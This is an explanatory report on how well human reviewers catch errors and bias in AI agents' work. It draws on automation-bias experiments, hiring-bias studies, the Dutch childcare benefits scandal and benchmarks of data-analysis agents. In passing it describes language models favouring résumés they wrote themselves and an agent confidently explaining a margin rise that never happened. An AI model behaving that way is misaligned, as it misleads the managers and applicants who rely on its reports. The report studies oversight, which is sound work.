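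Training in the use of AI doesn't solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors ranked the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with unaltered recommendations, the doctors given flawed advice were right in about 62% of the cases where the advice contained errors.

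Neither experiment had a group without AI, so some of the wrong answers may have come from difficult cases rather than the advice. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy significantly below what people achieved unaided. A reviewer who sees a wrong recommendation can therefore be less accurate than one who sees none.

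### Which errors people find

The largest of these experiments is also the closest to checking a management report. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. Workers saw each table with a figure supposedly extracted by AI and said whether the figure was correct. After three introductory tables, each worker checked seven more, four of which came with a wrong figure.

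| What was wrong with the figure | Share of workers who noticed |
|---|---|
| misspelt, for example with two digits confused | 82% |
| taken from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| in the table, but excluded by the rules for what counts | 31% |

The rules were at the bottom of every screen, so the workers who missed the third type of error had the information they needed but didn't know how to apply it. Workers also needed to understand the rules to recognize correct figures. Just 21% accepted a figure that was correct only under a particular method of counting emissions from electricity.

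A single detection rate for a reviewer is therefore misleading. In the parts-order calculation, review would be worth its cost for losses above about $1,030 if the buyer caught 82% of errors, but only for losses above about $2,740 if the buyer caught 31%. Similarly, a finance manager might notice a margin reported as 82% when the ledger has 28%, but miss a freight bill assigned to the wrong quarter under the company's accounting rules.

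The workers spent an average of 48 seconds on each of the last seven tables. Across all ten, they spent almost as long on wrong figures (54 seconds) as on right ones (55 seconds), which suggests that most of the errors didn't make them hesitate. Workers with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptics, who rejected more correct figures but were more accurate overall.

### Which remedies helped

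The simplest way to reduce over-reliance on a recommendation is to have people decide before they see it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports that earlier research found this effective. It doesn't eliminate over-reliance, though. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. The AI's advice moved them across an important threshold of 25% in only 67 of 560 assessments, and they were right to switch in 29 of those cases and wrong in 38.

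The paper reports an automation bias rate of about 7% (38 of 560). This can't be compared directly with the radiologists' results, which look much worse, because the 560 include every case where the AI was right or where the expert was already wrong. The study also didn't compare these experts with experts who saw the advice first.

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) used the same order with 12 experienced teachers, who scored 12 teaching videos before seeing an AI's scores. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. Given one altered score and one correct score, a teacher had a 77% chance of agreeing less with the altered one, compared with 50% for guessing. Where the AI's scores were unaltered, the teachers' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw them. The researchers measured error against reference scores that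 took the AI's comments into account, which probably makes this improvement look larger than it was.

Judging first is slow because the reviewer does the whole task before using the agent's work. The buyer would have to work out how many bearings the factory needs, which may take 20 minutes instead of two. Spending that long may be reasonable for the postponed inspection but not for each of hundreds of parts orders.

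Explanations take less time, but their effect depends on what they contain. As *Trusting the Tool* summarises, they can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's output is easier than doing the task alone. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant effect of explanations on the combined performance of people and AI. In the 2026 update, people gained more from AI when it gave explanations, but that result comes from comparing different experiments and doesn't show that people caught more errors. In the gross margin example, a paragraph about rising freight costs would probably make the wrong figure more believable. A list of the freight bills behind the figure, sorted by invoice number, would show the duplicate entries next to each other.

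Software can also help people search the evidence. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that carries out scientific research and records each step, along with "audit agents" that answer questions about the record. The researchers asked people to look for errors they had inserted. The share of reported findings that matched an inserted error was nine times as high for people with audit agents as for people who had only the paper and the code. This ratio doesn't show how many errors remained, since it could describe a rise from 2% to 18% or from 10% to 90%. The system's developers also ran the test themselves. Still, this is the largest improvement in any of these experiments, and it came from giving people a practical way to check.

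*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a warning signal. Seventy-two doctors diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, and the recommendations for three cases contained deliberate, serious errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light accuracy rating for each case. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other doctors (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9).

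A traffic light takes only a moment to read, so this remedy is promising for large numbers of recommendations. But the rating was the average of three other AI models' ratings, and different models often make the same mistakes, as the software repair tests showed. If all three had missed an error, the doctor would have seen a green light next to it. The trial also doesn't show whether the general figure or the rating for each case produced the effect.

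Paying for accuracy had no meaningful effect in Beck and colleagues' experiment. They offered half the workers a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they were among the most accurate 10%. A larger or more attainable bonus might have worked better, but it wouldn't have helped workers who didn't understand the rules. Making it more work to reject a figure did change behaviour. Workers who had to enter the correct value for each figure they rejected made fewer rejections and missed more errors, but they also made fewer false rejections and were slightly more accurate overall (68% against 66%). A company that fears missed errors more than false alarms should make rejecting an order as quick as approving it, and ask for the reason later.

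The evidence that smaller workloads help reviewers is indirect. Under time pressure, the pathology experts gave in to wrong advice about as often as they did without it, but their estimates were less accurate. Slower online workers missed fewer errors but also rejected more correct figures, after the researchers allowed for differences such as age and attitude to AI. People who choose to work slowly may be more careful in other ways, so this doesn't prove that giving a hurried reviewer more time would have the same effect.

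Planting test errors measures how well reviewers detect errors but may not improve their detection. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, half of the workers saw three wrong figures in a row at the start. They did no better on the next seven tables than workers who started with three correct figures. Telling reviewers which errors they missed might make them more alert, but the experiment didn't test this.

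| Remedy | Effect | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|
| Judge before seeing the recommendation | less over-reliance, though experts still gave up correct judgements | the whole task, done by hand |
| A tool for searching the evidence | nine times the share of findings that matched planted errors | depends on how much the reviewer asks |
| An accuracy rating for each case | diagnostic scores 7.6 points higher | probably seconds |
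| An explanation without evidence | mixed, sometimes harmful | reading time |
| A small bonus for accuracy | none | none |
| Less time pressure | smaller errors, but no fewer | more minutes per case |
| Planted errors | a way to measure detection, with no proven effect on it | time spent on false cases |

### From the experiment to the working day

Planted errors are far more common in these experiments than real errors would be in a good agent's work. Four in 18 of the doctors' drafts were wrong, as were 12 in 40 of the later mammogram suggestions and four in seven of the emissions figures. If a company's agent is wrong only 2% of the time, its reviewers will probably catch a smaller share of the errors than reviewers did in the experiments. An hour-long experiment also can't show how reviewers' attention changes over a year. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*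 (2026) reports that on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, human comments per thousand lines of AI-assisted code fell by June 2026 to 36% of their level in early 2024. The rate for other code also fell, to 46%.

Other differences favour reviewers at work. They may know the agent's usual mistakes, can phone a colleague, and will be affected by the result. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in real clinics where some doctors received an AI's assessment of the patient and others didn't. A program trained to distinguish the two groups' notes did little better than chance, so there was no sign that the doctors had copied the AI. But the researchers hadn't planted any errors in the AI's assessments, and doctors who think independently about most patients might still accept a wrong assessment of a particular patient.

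People at work can also ignore AI output. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 staff at a large New York health system used only 19.4% of the replies that AI had drafted for them. This may reflect good judgement, or the drafts may not have been needed, since 80% of the drafts were for messages that got no reply. Someone at a checkpoint can't ignore the AI's output in this way, because the order waits until they decide.

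### Ben Green's objection to human oversight

If people are this poor at catching errors, requiring a person to check may do more harm than good. Ben Green (2022) argues this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which examines 41 policies that let governments use algorithms in important decisions on the condition that a person oversees them. Green argues that the research shows people can't oversee algorithms reliably, because they defer to wrong advice and override right advice. In his view, the requirement then makes a faulty system look acceptable and shifts the blame for its errors to the person who was supposed to catch them.

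Green wants the agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The justification and evidence would be open to democratic review before the system goes into use. Dinstein and Kim, writing for the IAPP, share part of his concern and warn that requiring human oversight can create "a false sense of security".

The effect that Green describes can occur even when everyone acts in good faith. Suppose the manufacturer would normally reject an ordering agent that gets more than 2% of orders wrong. A supplier offers a cheaper one that gets 4% wrong, and the managers accept it because a buyer will check every order. If the buyer catches a third of the errors, as Biro's doctors did, about 2.7% of orders still go out wrong, which is more than with the better agent and no reviewer.

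The University of Kent's *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?* argues that a reviewer can add valuable judgement if they have the right information, enough time and the ability to act on what they find. Medical dictation offers some support for this. *For the record* reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A reviewer who heard the conversation, or can replay it, can compare the note with what was said. But this kind of review takes time, and in simulations of AI-written notes, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft.

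The experiments support Green's pessimism about reviewers who see little more than the recommendation and are no better than the machine at the task, but they don't support a general claim that people can't oversee AI. The same online workers caught 82% of one type of error and 31% of another, and people who were better than the AI at recognising birds improved its results considerably. Green's demand for evidence holds up better, because nobody could have guessed these rates from a description of the reviewer's role. Experiments on individual reviewers can't settle whether a checkpoint makes managers accept worse systems.

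### When a checkpoint counts

A reviewer needs information that the agent didn't produce, such as an engineer's physical examination of the press or the original invoices for the margin. In the emissions experiment, workers had the full table in front of them and still missed about one in five of the misspelt figures, so access to the information isn't enough.

Reviewers also need the skill to recognise the error. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as beginners. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with only 20 trainee radiologists, also found that more training gave strong protection. The manufacturer's recruiter may interview applicants very well but have no training in comparing rankings across groups, which this checkpoint requires. The company should test its reviewers on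 the types of error that would harm it most, because a good score on spotting transposed digits doesn't predict whether someone will notice a misapplied rule.

A reviewer needs enough time to check the evidence. If it takes an hour to trace a reported margin to its invoices, a manager with five minutes can only judge whether the figure sounds plausible.

Few experiments have tested the effect of a reviewer's authority to reject recommendations, because participants can normally reject whatever they like without annoying a colleague or stopping a production line. The results on effort suggest that even small obstacles matter. If the engineer can approve a postponement with one click but needs a supervisor's signature to refuse it, some bad postponements that the engineer would otherwise have stopped will go through.

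The evidence on incentives is also weak, since a small bonus made no difference. At the least, a company should not penalise an engineer when an inspection they requested finds nothing wrong. Most justified inspections will find nothing, because the dangerous wear is rare.

If any of these conditions is missing, the company should assume that reviewers will catch almost no errors until a test with planted errors shows otherwise. It can then give the reviewer what is missing, forbid the agent from making that kind of recommendation, or openly accept the risk instead of recording that a person approved the recommendation.

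## Studies of review when the data may be biased

The reviewers in those experiments had a mistake to find, such as a mistyped emissions figure or a wrong diagnosis. A biased ranking of job applicants may contain no mistake of that kind, because the agent can give a plausible reason for each applicant's place.

### How the data become biased

Some records are unrepresentative. If 950 of the manufacturer's last 1,000 machine operators were men, the agent has only 50 women's careers to learn from, so it will probably judge women less accurately, even if nobody ever treated them unfairly. More records of women would help.

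More records don't help if the agent treats past decisions as correct answers, because it will copy any prejudice behind them. The company could instead train it on how well people did the job, but it only knows this for the people it hired. If earlier recruiters rejected every operator with a career break, the company has no records of how such people perform and would have to hire some of them to find out.

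Removing gender from the records may not remove its influence, because other facts can indicate it. Career breaks and part-time work are more common among women, so an agent that gives people lower scores for either will tend to rank women lower even when the records omit gender.

An agent built on a language model can also have biases that aren't in the company's records. *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) simulated résumé screening and found significant gender and racial discrimination by some systems, especially against Black men. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, 2025) found that language models prefer résumés they wrote themselves. In simulations, candidates who wrote their résumés with the same model the employer used were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified candidates who wrote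 their own. A recruiter can't detect this bias by reading a shortlisted résumé, because the résumé just looks well written.

### Confident and wrong about one group

A company might let the agent decide the cases it is confident about and send the rest to a recruiter. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) showed how this can go wrong, using five datasets of photographs, X-rays and texts in which a misleading clue often accompanies the right answer.

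In one dataset, the task was to recognise fluid around the lung on a chest X-ray. Doctors commonly treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can score well by detecting the tube instead of the fluid. Such a model fails on patients who have the fluid but no tube, and these patients matter most because they may be untreated. The model would still be confident in these wrong answers, because it treats the missing tube as clear evidence that there is no fluid.

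When the models answered only the cases they were more confident about, average accuracy rose on all five datasets. The results were worse for the group on which each model was least accurate to begin with. On the hair-colour photographs, accuracy for this group fell. On three other datasets, including the X-rays, it rose at some confidence thresholds and fell at others. On the fifth, which contained pairs of sentences, it rose from 65% to 75% when the model answered half the cases, compared with a rise from 77% to 95% for the next-worst group.

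The calculation behind these results is simple. At any threshold, a group's accuracy is the number of confident right answers divided by the number of all confident answers:

accuracy above the threshold = confident and right ÷ (confident and right + confident and wrong)

Raising the threshold removes both right and wrong answers from the accuracy calculation, so it improves a group's accuracy only if it removes a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones. The table shows this for 1,000 invented applicants, each of whom the agent judges suitable or unsuitable.

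| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 |
| Agent's accuracy on all of them | 90% | 70% |
| Low confidence, sent to the recruiter | 100, of which 60 wrong | 50, of which 10 wrong |
| High confidence, decided by the agent | 700, of which 20 wrong | 150, of which 50 wrong |
| Agent's accuracy on those it decides | 97% | 67% |

With the trigger, the accuracy of the agent's own decisions rises from 86% to 92% across all applicants but falls from 70% to 67% for women. The trigger therefore appears to work if accuracy is measured only across all applicants. A perfect recruiter would correct all 70 errors sent for review, which would help women, but less than men. Another 70 errors would remain, 50 of them concerning women, who make up a fifth of the applicants.

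Jones and colleagues also tested a remedy by training models to be about equally accurate for every group. A confidence threshold then improved the results for each group. This training requires knowing which group each example belongs to. The manufacturer probably can't retrain a model it rents from a supplier, but it can compare the agent's accuracy for men and women in a sample review before it sets a threshold.

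The tests used image and text classifiers, which are much simpler than today's agents. They show that a confidence trigger can widen a gap between groups, but they do not show how often this happens in hiring.

### A gap that single files don't show

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to the manufacturer, and the agent selects 30 of the men and 18 of the women for interview. The women's selection rate is 0.6 times the men's. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that American regulators introduced in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination.

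A recruiter who reads ten files from each group will see about three selected men and two selected women, an unremarkable difference. In about 35% of such samples, the agent will have selected at least as many women as men. The recruiter may also agree with every selection, because the rejected women were only slightly weaker on whatever the agent measured.

The full totals are more informative, but they don't prove bias either. If men and women had the same chance of selection, a gap of 12 or more between the groups would still arise about 6% of the time. The ratio alone is even weaker evidence. With 100 applicants in each group and an equal 24% chance of selection, it would fall below 0.8 by luck roughly a third of the time. The company needs about 200 applicants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap between selection rates of 30% and 18% with the usual statistical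 test. A small company may have to combine several years of hiring data.

A real gap can also have different causes. Suppose 60 of the men and 36 of the women had the welding certificate that the job advertisement required, and the agent selected half of each group. It treated men and women with the certificate equally, but the ratio is still 0.6. The company should then ask whether operators need the certificate at all, a question that reviewing the agent's reasoning would not raise.

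### Do people correct biased advice?

For the European Commission's Joint Research Centre study *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant to hire or lend to from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes or decided how much of a loan to repay. The better the chosen applicant had done, the more the professional earned.

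A third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account, and the rest saw grades from a "fair" AI that did not. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the AI users which version they had and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

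The professionals followed the two AIs equally, but not very closely. When the AI graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Even so, professionals with the generic AI favoured men, while those who decided alone favoured women. With the fair AI, the gender gap disappeared but the preference for Germans remained.

Reviewers can reject much of an AI's advice and still pass on its bias. To correct the bias, they have to reject the biased recommendations more often than the others, and a general warning didn't enable them to do that. In interviews, 13 of the professionals explained that they saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on how their earlier choices had turned out.

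Leaving out gender and nationality lowered the fair AI's measured accuracy from about 91% to about 85%, although the researchers had no separate test data to confirm these figures. A company that rewards its reviewers only for accurate predictions may therefore encourage them to use the discriminatory version.

People followed biased advice much more closely in a 2025 hiring experiment at the University of Washington. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues gave 528 people online four minutes to choose three of five male candidates to interview. Two white candidates and two Black, Asian or Hispanic candidates were equally qualified, and the fifth was clearly unsuitable. Participants first chose without AI, then with simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Since they had to pick three, they almost always chose two from one group and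 one from the other.

The table gives the results for well-paid jobs, such as computer systems analyst.

| AI advice | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants chose more white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severely biased towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
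| Severely biased against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants' choices matched the AI's almost exactly when the bias was moderate, and they resisted slightly when it was severe. Even people who called the recommendations poor were swayed by them. When the AI recommended only non-white candidates for well-paid jobs, they were about 45 percentage points less likely to choose a white majority than without AI.

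The experiment probably overstates how closely a recruiter would follow biased advice about candidates of clearly different quality. Participants had little time to judge equally good résumés, so they lost nothing by accepting the AI's suggestion. But a company would find bias hardest to notice when candidates are equally good, because every recommended candidate deserves an interview.

Some participants first took a test of unconscious associations between race and social status, similar to tests used in workplace bias training. Taking the test appeared to increase choices that went against stereotypes by about 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The result is too uncertain to justify relying on such training as a safeguard.

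### The Dutch benefits case

The Netherlands helps families pay for rent and childcare. For years, its tax administration wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and demanded money back, often tens of thousands of euros. A computer model that selected applications for manual review was one part of this scandal.

*Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021), a letter to parliament, explains the model that the Dutch benefits agency used from April 2013 to November 2019. Each month, the model scored applications for rent and childcare benefits from 0 to 1 for the risk that they contained errors. The average score was 0.05. Staff reviewed the applications with the highest scores, and the number they reviewed depended on how many staff were available. Until the review was finished, the agency withheld payments from new applicants, sometimes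 for months, and withheld any increase that current recipients had requested.

For childcare, the model used facts such as income, benefit debts, number of children, whether the parent had a partner, and the distance between home and nursery. Not having Dutch nationality also raised an applicant's score. The agency's staff trained the model mainly on applications that colleagues had judged correct or incorrect. They later added the results of reviews that the model itself had triggered, so past decisions served as correct answers.

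The agency also added randomly selected applications. According to the Ministerie van Financiën, the influence of nationality declined as the model received more examples of correct applications from people without Dutch nationality. The agency removed the indicator from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the rent model after April 2019. Feedback doesn't always entrench a bias, but the correction here took more than five years.

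In 2020, the country's data protection authority ruled that the use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. Nationality had also entered the model indirectly, through the age of a person's citizen service number, which the agency used to estimate how long someone had been in the country. A second letter, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2022), acknowledged that this indicator was linked to nationality.

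Staff, not the model, made every decision about whether a family was entitled to a benefit, and they knew neither the family's risk score nor why it had been selected. Withholding the score should reduce automation bias, much as judging a case before seeing a recommendation does, but it also meant that staff couldn't question why a family had been selected.

The reviewers checked whether each application met the legal requirements, which the agency applied strictly until the end of 2019. A reviewer who followed the rules correctly could ruin a family by stopping a childcare benefit and reclaiming it because a document was missing or a parent hadn't paid a small part of their own contribution. Sometimes the parents had sent the document and the agency had failed to record it properly.

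The benefits agency later examined 2,400 files to find out whether its staff had treated the selected families more harshly than others. Its report, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), found no sign that they had. Families selected through another check were treated much the same, and none of the files contained data on nationality. The study compared procedures and didn't reassess whether the decisions were right. One of its two comparison groups proved unsuitable.

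Equal treatment after selection did little to protect families, because the process was harsh for everyone who entered it. In the sample of childcare cases selected by the model, 221 families didn't reply fully to a request for information, and the agency sent a reminder to only 71 of them. In the comparison group, it reminded 14 out of 197.

If a model selects 3% of one group and 1% of another, and reviewers cut the benefits of 65% of the selected families in each, the first group loses benefits three times as often, even though each reviewer treated both groups the same. In the Dutch case, reviewers checked nearly 93,000 selected applications and reduced or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of them. This high share partly reflected how strict the rules were, but the agency could have taken it as proof that the model worked.

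Between 2014 and 2019, staff reviewed about 79,000 people the model had selected. According to the Ministerie van Financiën, people who were single, had low incomes or lacked Dutch nationality were over-represented. There was a legitimate reason for some of this, since people with low incomes receive the highest benefits. The agency regularly evaluated the model's technical performance, the reviews and the money recovered, but it didn't sufficiently examine whom the model selected. Reviewers couldn't have discovered the over-representation by looking at one family at a time.

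### What an individual review can do

A person who reviews a single file can still consider facts that totals don't show. A recruiter may know that a foreign certificate is equivalent to the one in the advertisement, or learn in a phone call that an applicant spent her career break repairing farm machinery. In a case study on lending, the German research institute HIIG considers human judgement indispensable in ambiguous cases. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study likewise saw assessing an applicant's specific situation as their contribution.

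A person can also hear an appeal. In the Dutch sample of childcare cases selected by the model, the agency accepted 46 of 67 objections and requests for revision. The researchers chose the sample by outcome, so this isn't the success rate for all families. The nearly 93,000 selected applications led to only 3,700 formal objections. Appeals helped some of the families who made them but didn't change the method used to select applications.

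A file should therefore go to a recruiter when it contains something the agent can't interpret, when an important document is missing, or when the applicant objects. The recruiter needs the original documents and a way to contact the applicant. They also need permission to make an exception, which the Dutch reviewers largely lacked.

### When to check the data and the totals

Somebody has to examine the records and the results for whole groups to find a biased pattern. The manufacturer should do this before it first uses the ranking, and again whenever it changes the model, the training data or the job requirements. The examiner would ask who is missing from the records, who decided which past applicants counted as good, and which facts might stand in for gender or origin.

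The examiner can also give the agent the same CV twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's. If the ranking changes, the agent is reacting to the name. Even if it doesn't, the agent may be marking down career breaks, so the company should vary those as well.

Once the ranking is in use, the company should investigate if the selection ratio falls below 0.8. It should pause the ranking for that kind of job if the numbers are large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. Reading more individual files would repeat the recruiter's original problem. The investigators should compare applicants with similar qualifications and find the stage where the gap appears, since the agent may rank both groups fairly after a faulty filter has removed many women.

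Selection rates by gender and by race can both look acceptable while a smaller group does badly. Suppose 50 people from each of four groups apply, and the agent selects 18 white men, 8 Black men, 12 white women and 18 Black women. Men's selection rate is 0.87 times women's, and Black applicants' rate is also 0.87 times white applicants', so both ratios pass the four-fifths rule. Yet Black men have less than half the white men's chance of selection. The company will see this gap only if it looks at gender and race together, and with only 50 people in each group, it would need more data to be sure of the gap's size.

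A company can only compare groups that it thinks of and has data on. Xu compared applicants who used the same language model as the employer with those who used another, which few companies would think to do. Ethnicity is a more obvious comparison, but many applicants won't state theirs, and European data protection law restricts collecting it.

None of these checks shows how the rejected applicants would have performed. To find out, the manufacturer could interview a few randomly chosen applicants the agent ranked low, perhaps five in every 100, and give them the same practical test as the others. If they do as well as the applicants the agent ranked high, the ranking is of little use, whatever its selection ratio. The interviews would take a few hours, and the results would also give the agent better data to learn from.

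| Trigger | What waits | What the check can find |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't interpret part of a file | one application | facts that the agent misunderstood |
| An applicant objects | one rejection | errors that the applicant knows about |
| A new model, new data or new job requirements | the whole ranking method | missing groups, biased past decisions and stand-ins |
| A selection ratio below 0.8 | rankings for that kind of job, if chance is an unlikely cause | a gap that no single file shows |

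### What if the reviewers are biased too?

Adding a person to correct a biased agent can introduce that person's own bias. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the professionals tended to prefer applicants from their own country, and they partly overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences. But in the University of Washington's experiment, participants who decided without AI chose white and non-white candidates at about the same rate. An employer can't assume that its own recruiters resemble either group.

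Removing the recruiters wouldn't remove human bias, because the agent may have learned from their earlier decisions. It would also leave nobody to recognise the foreign certificate or answer an objection.

Gaudeul and colleagues suggest overseeing human overrides as well as the AI. The manufacturer could ask recruiters to record a reason whenever they depart from the ranking, and accept only reasons related to the job, such as "has operated this type of press for six years" rather than "wouldn't fit into the team". This won't stop a prejudiced recruiter who is good at finding acceptable reasons, so the manufacturer also has to count the results.

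Suppose the agent selects 24 of 100 men and 24 of 100 women. The recruiters then replace four of the selected women with four men, each time for a reason that sounds sensible. The final list has 28 men and 20 women, so the ratio of women to men is 0.71. Checking only the agent's ranking would miss this disparity. The company has to calculate the ratio both before and after the recruiters' changes. If only the second ratio is low, the company should investigate those changes instead of retraining the agent.

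## Tests and cases of AI analysis in management reports

The false fall in gross margin showed that triggers based on actions don't flag an agent's analysis for review, even though managers may use that analysis to set next year's budget.

Companies already use agents for analysis on a large scale. Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, report that Uber's system for questioning its databases handles over 1.2 million queries a month. Reviewing each one for two minutes would take 40,000 hours a month, the work of about 250 people. According to *Argo-Bench* (2026), agents now also publish dashboards for whole companies and act on what they find, for instance by banning accounts that look fraudulent. If a company required a person to approve each ban, that person would see the account's name but probably not the calculation that made it look suspicious.

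### From a question to a decision

Suppose the manufacturer's American subsidiary had revenue of $10.0 million and direct costs of $7.0 million in each of the last two quarters, for a gross margin of 30%. A manager asks the agent for the margin on orders shipped last quarter. The agent writes a query, an instruction to retrieve data from a database. One table holds the price of each order and another holds the delivery dates, so the query has to join them by matching each order with its deliveries.

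Some orders went out in two deliveries. The join creates a row for every delivery, and each row carries the full price of the order. If one order for $1,000 went out in a single delivery and another for $2,000 in two, the joined table has three rows that add up to $5,000 instead of $3,000. The subsidiary split $0.5 million of its orders in this way, so the agent finds revenue of $10.5 million. The costs come from the ledger and stay at $7.0 million:

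($10.5 million − $7.0 million) ÷ $10.5 million = 33.3%

The agent writes that the margin rose from 30% to 33.3% because revenue grew by 5% while costs held steady. Every statement agrees with the agent's own table, but the table's revenue figure doesn't match the ledger, which shows $10.0 million. The manager had planned to hire four more operators if the margin passed 32%, and hires them without checking the ledger, which would have taken a few minutes.

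The join is only one of the places where the report could have gone wrong.

| Step | A possible error | What the manager sees |
|---|---|---|
| Question | the manager means orders shipped, but the agent counts orders placed | a margin for the wrong set of orders |
| Query | the join counts split shipments twice | a normal-looking total |
| Table | one warehouse's records are missing | a total that seems complete |
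| Chart | the axis starts at 29% | a small rise that looks like a leap |
| Summary | the agent explains a rise that didn't happen | a convincing reason |
| Decision | the manager applies the company's margin to a single product line | a correct figure, used for the wrong purpose |

*DSABench* (2026), a test of agents that work with several databases, separates two early steps: finding the right database and requesting the right data from it. An agent may fail at either. A list of the databases used would reveal a missing warehouse, but not a double count caused by a wrong request.

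### How often agents get the answer wrong

Ma and colleagues interviewed six companies that were building such agents and wrote 104 questions based on the difficulties the companies faced. Each question requires at least two databases. An agent might have to match book numbers that are formatted differently in two databases, or find a date within a sentence. The best of three agents, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, was right 57% of the time on a single attempt. With five attempts at each question, the best agent answered 70% of the questions correctly at least once.

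When an agent crashes or gives no answer, the manager knows to ask somebody else, but a wrong answer can look ordinary. Among the runs that finished with a wrong answer, the agent had a sound plan but carried it out badly in 57%, had a plan that couldn't have worked in 31%, used the wrong data in 11%, and made no attempt in 1%. One program tried to identify men by searching for "male", which also matched "female". Another faulty plan averaged the average ratings of books, which gives a book with one review as much weight as a book with a thousand.

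These shares are approximate, because an AI model sorted the errors. One of the researchers checked 30 of its classifications and fully agreed with 20. A second model attributed 44% of the errors to bad execution and 42% to bad plans. Both models attributed far fewer to wrong data, so a manager who only asks which tables the agent used would miss most of the errors.

The amount of work an agent does is also a poor guide to whether its answer is right. In one test, researchers garbled the contract numbers in a set of government spending records. Agents that received no warning never noticed the problem. They took fewer steps than agents that were warned, and got the answer wrong. A reviewer might have taken their short logs, which showed no problems, as a good sign.

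*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 month-end accounting tasks. Accounting experts wrote the tasks for ten invented companies, hid contradictions in the files, and listed an average of about 14 criteria for each answer. Claude Fable 5 did best, meeting 56.4% of the criteria. It met 59.4% on reconciliation (matching two records and explaining the differences), 56.8% on explaining changes from a budget or an earlier period, and 51.0% on schedules and accruals, which include costs that the company has incurred but not yet paid.

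A report that meets only half of its criteria is still wrong. Each model tried each task eight times, and no model got more than 21.5% of the tasks entirely right in at least one attempt, or more than 2.6% in all eight. Because results vary between attempts, a company could catch some slips by running an analysis twice and comparing the answers. This would not catch an error the agent repeats, such as misunderstanding the delivery table in the same way and arriving at $10.5 million both times.

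Better software around the model is unlikely to remove the need for human review. A set-up designed for accounting work, tested by Benchek and colleagues, raised the average score by only 1.2 percentage points. Reasoning errors made up 59% to 79% of the failures they classified for the three best models.

*SynthCorp* (2026), a newer test, had more encouraging results. It uses questions about company databases whose rules are in policy memos, such as a memo that defines which orders to exclude. Claude Opus reached 94% accuracy and a DeepSeek model 90%, after the developers counted some disputed answers as correct. Removing a glossary of the definitions changed accuracy by less than three percentage points, because these two models found the definitions in the memos. The manufacturer would therefore help its agent by writing down how to count split shipments. A better way to search also reduced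 visible failures, cutting the share of runs that a weaker model left unanswered from 8.3% to 1.2%.

### Are the tests themselves correct?

The people who write a test's official answers can make the same mistakes as the agent. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) examined two popular tests in which an AI turns a question into a database query. They found errors or ambiguities in 52.8% of the questions in BIRD Mini-Dev and in 62.8% of the 121 questions in Spider 2.0-Snow that had public answers. The developers updated Spider 2.0-Snow's answers in October 2025, after this check.

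One BIRD question asks which state special school has the most pupils in grades 1 to 12. The official answer uses a column that includes kindergarten, so the test could mark down an agent that correctly left kindergarten pupils out. When Jin and Zhu corrected 100 questions and retested 16 agents, one agent's score rose from 62% to 81%, moving it from seventh place to first. A company that chose its agent from the original ranking might have picked a worse one.

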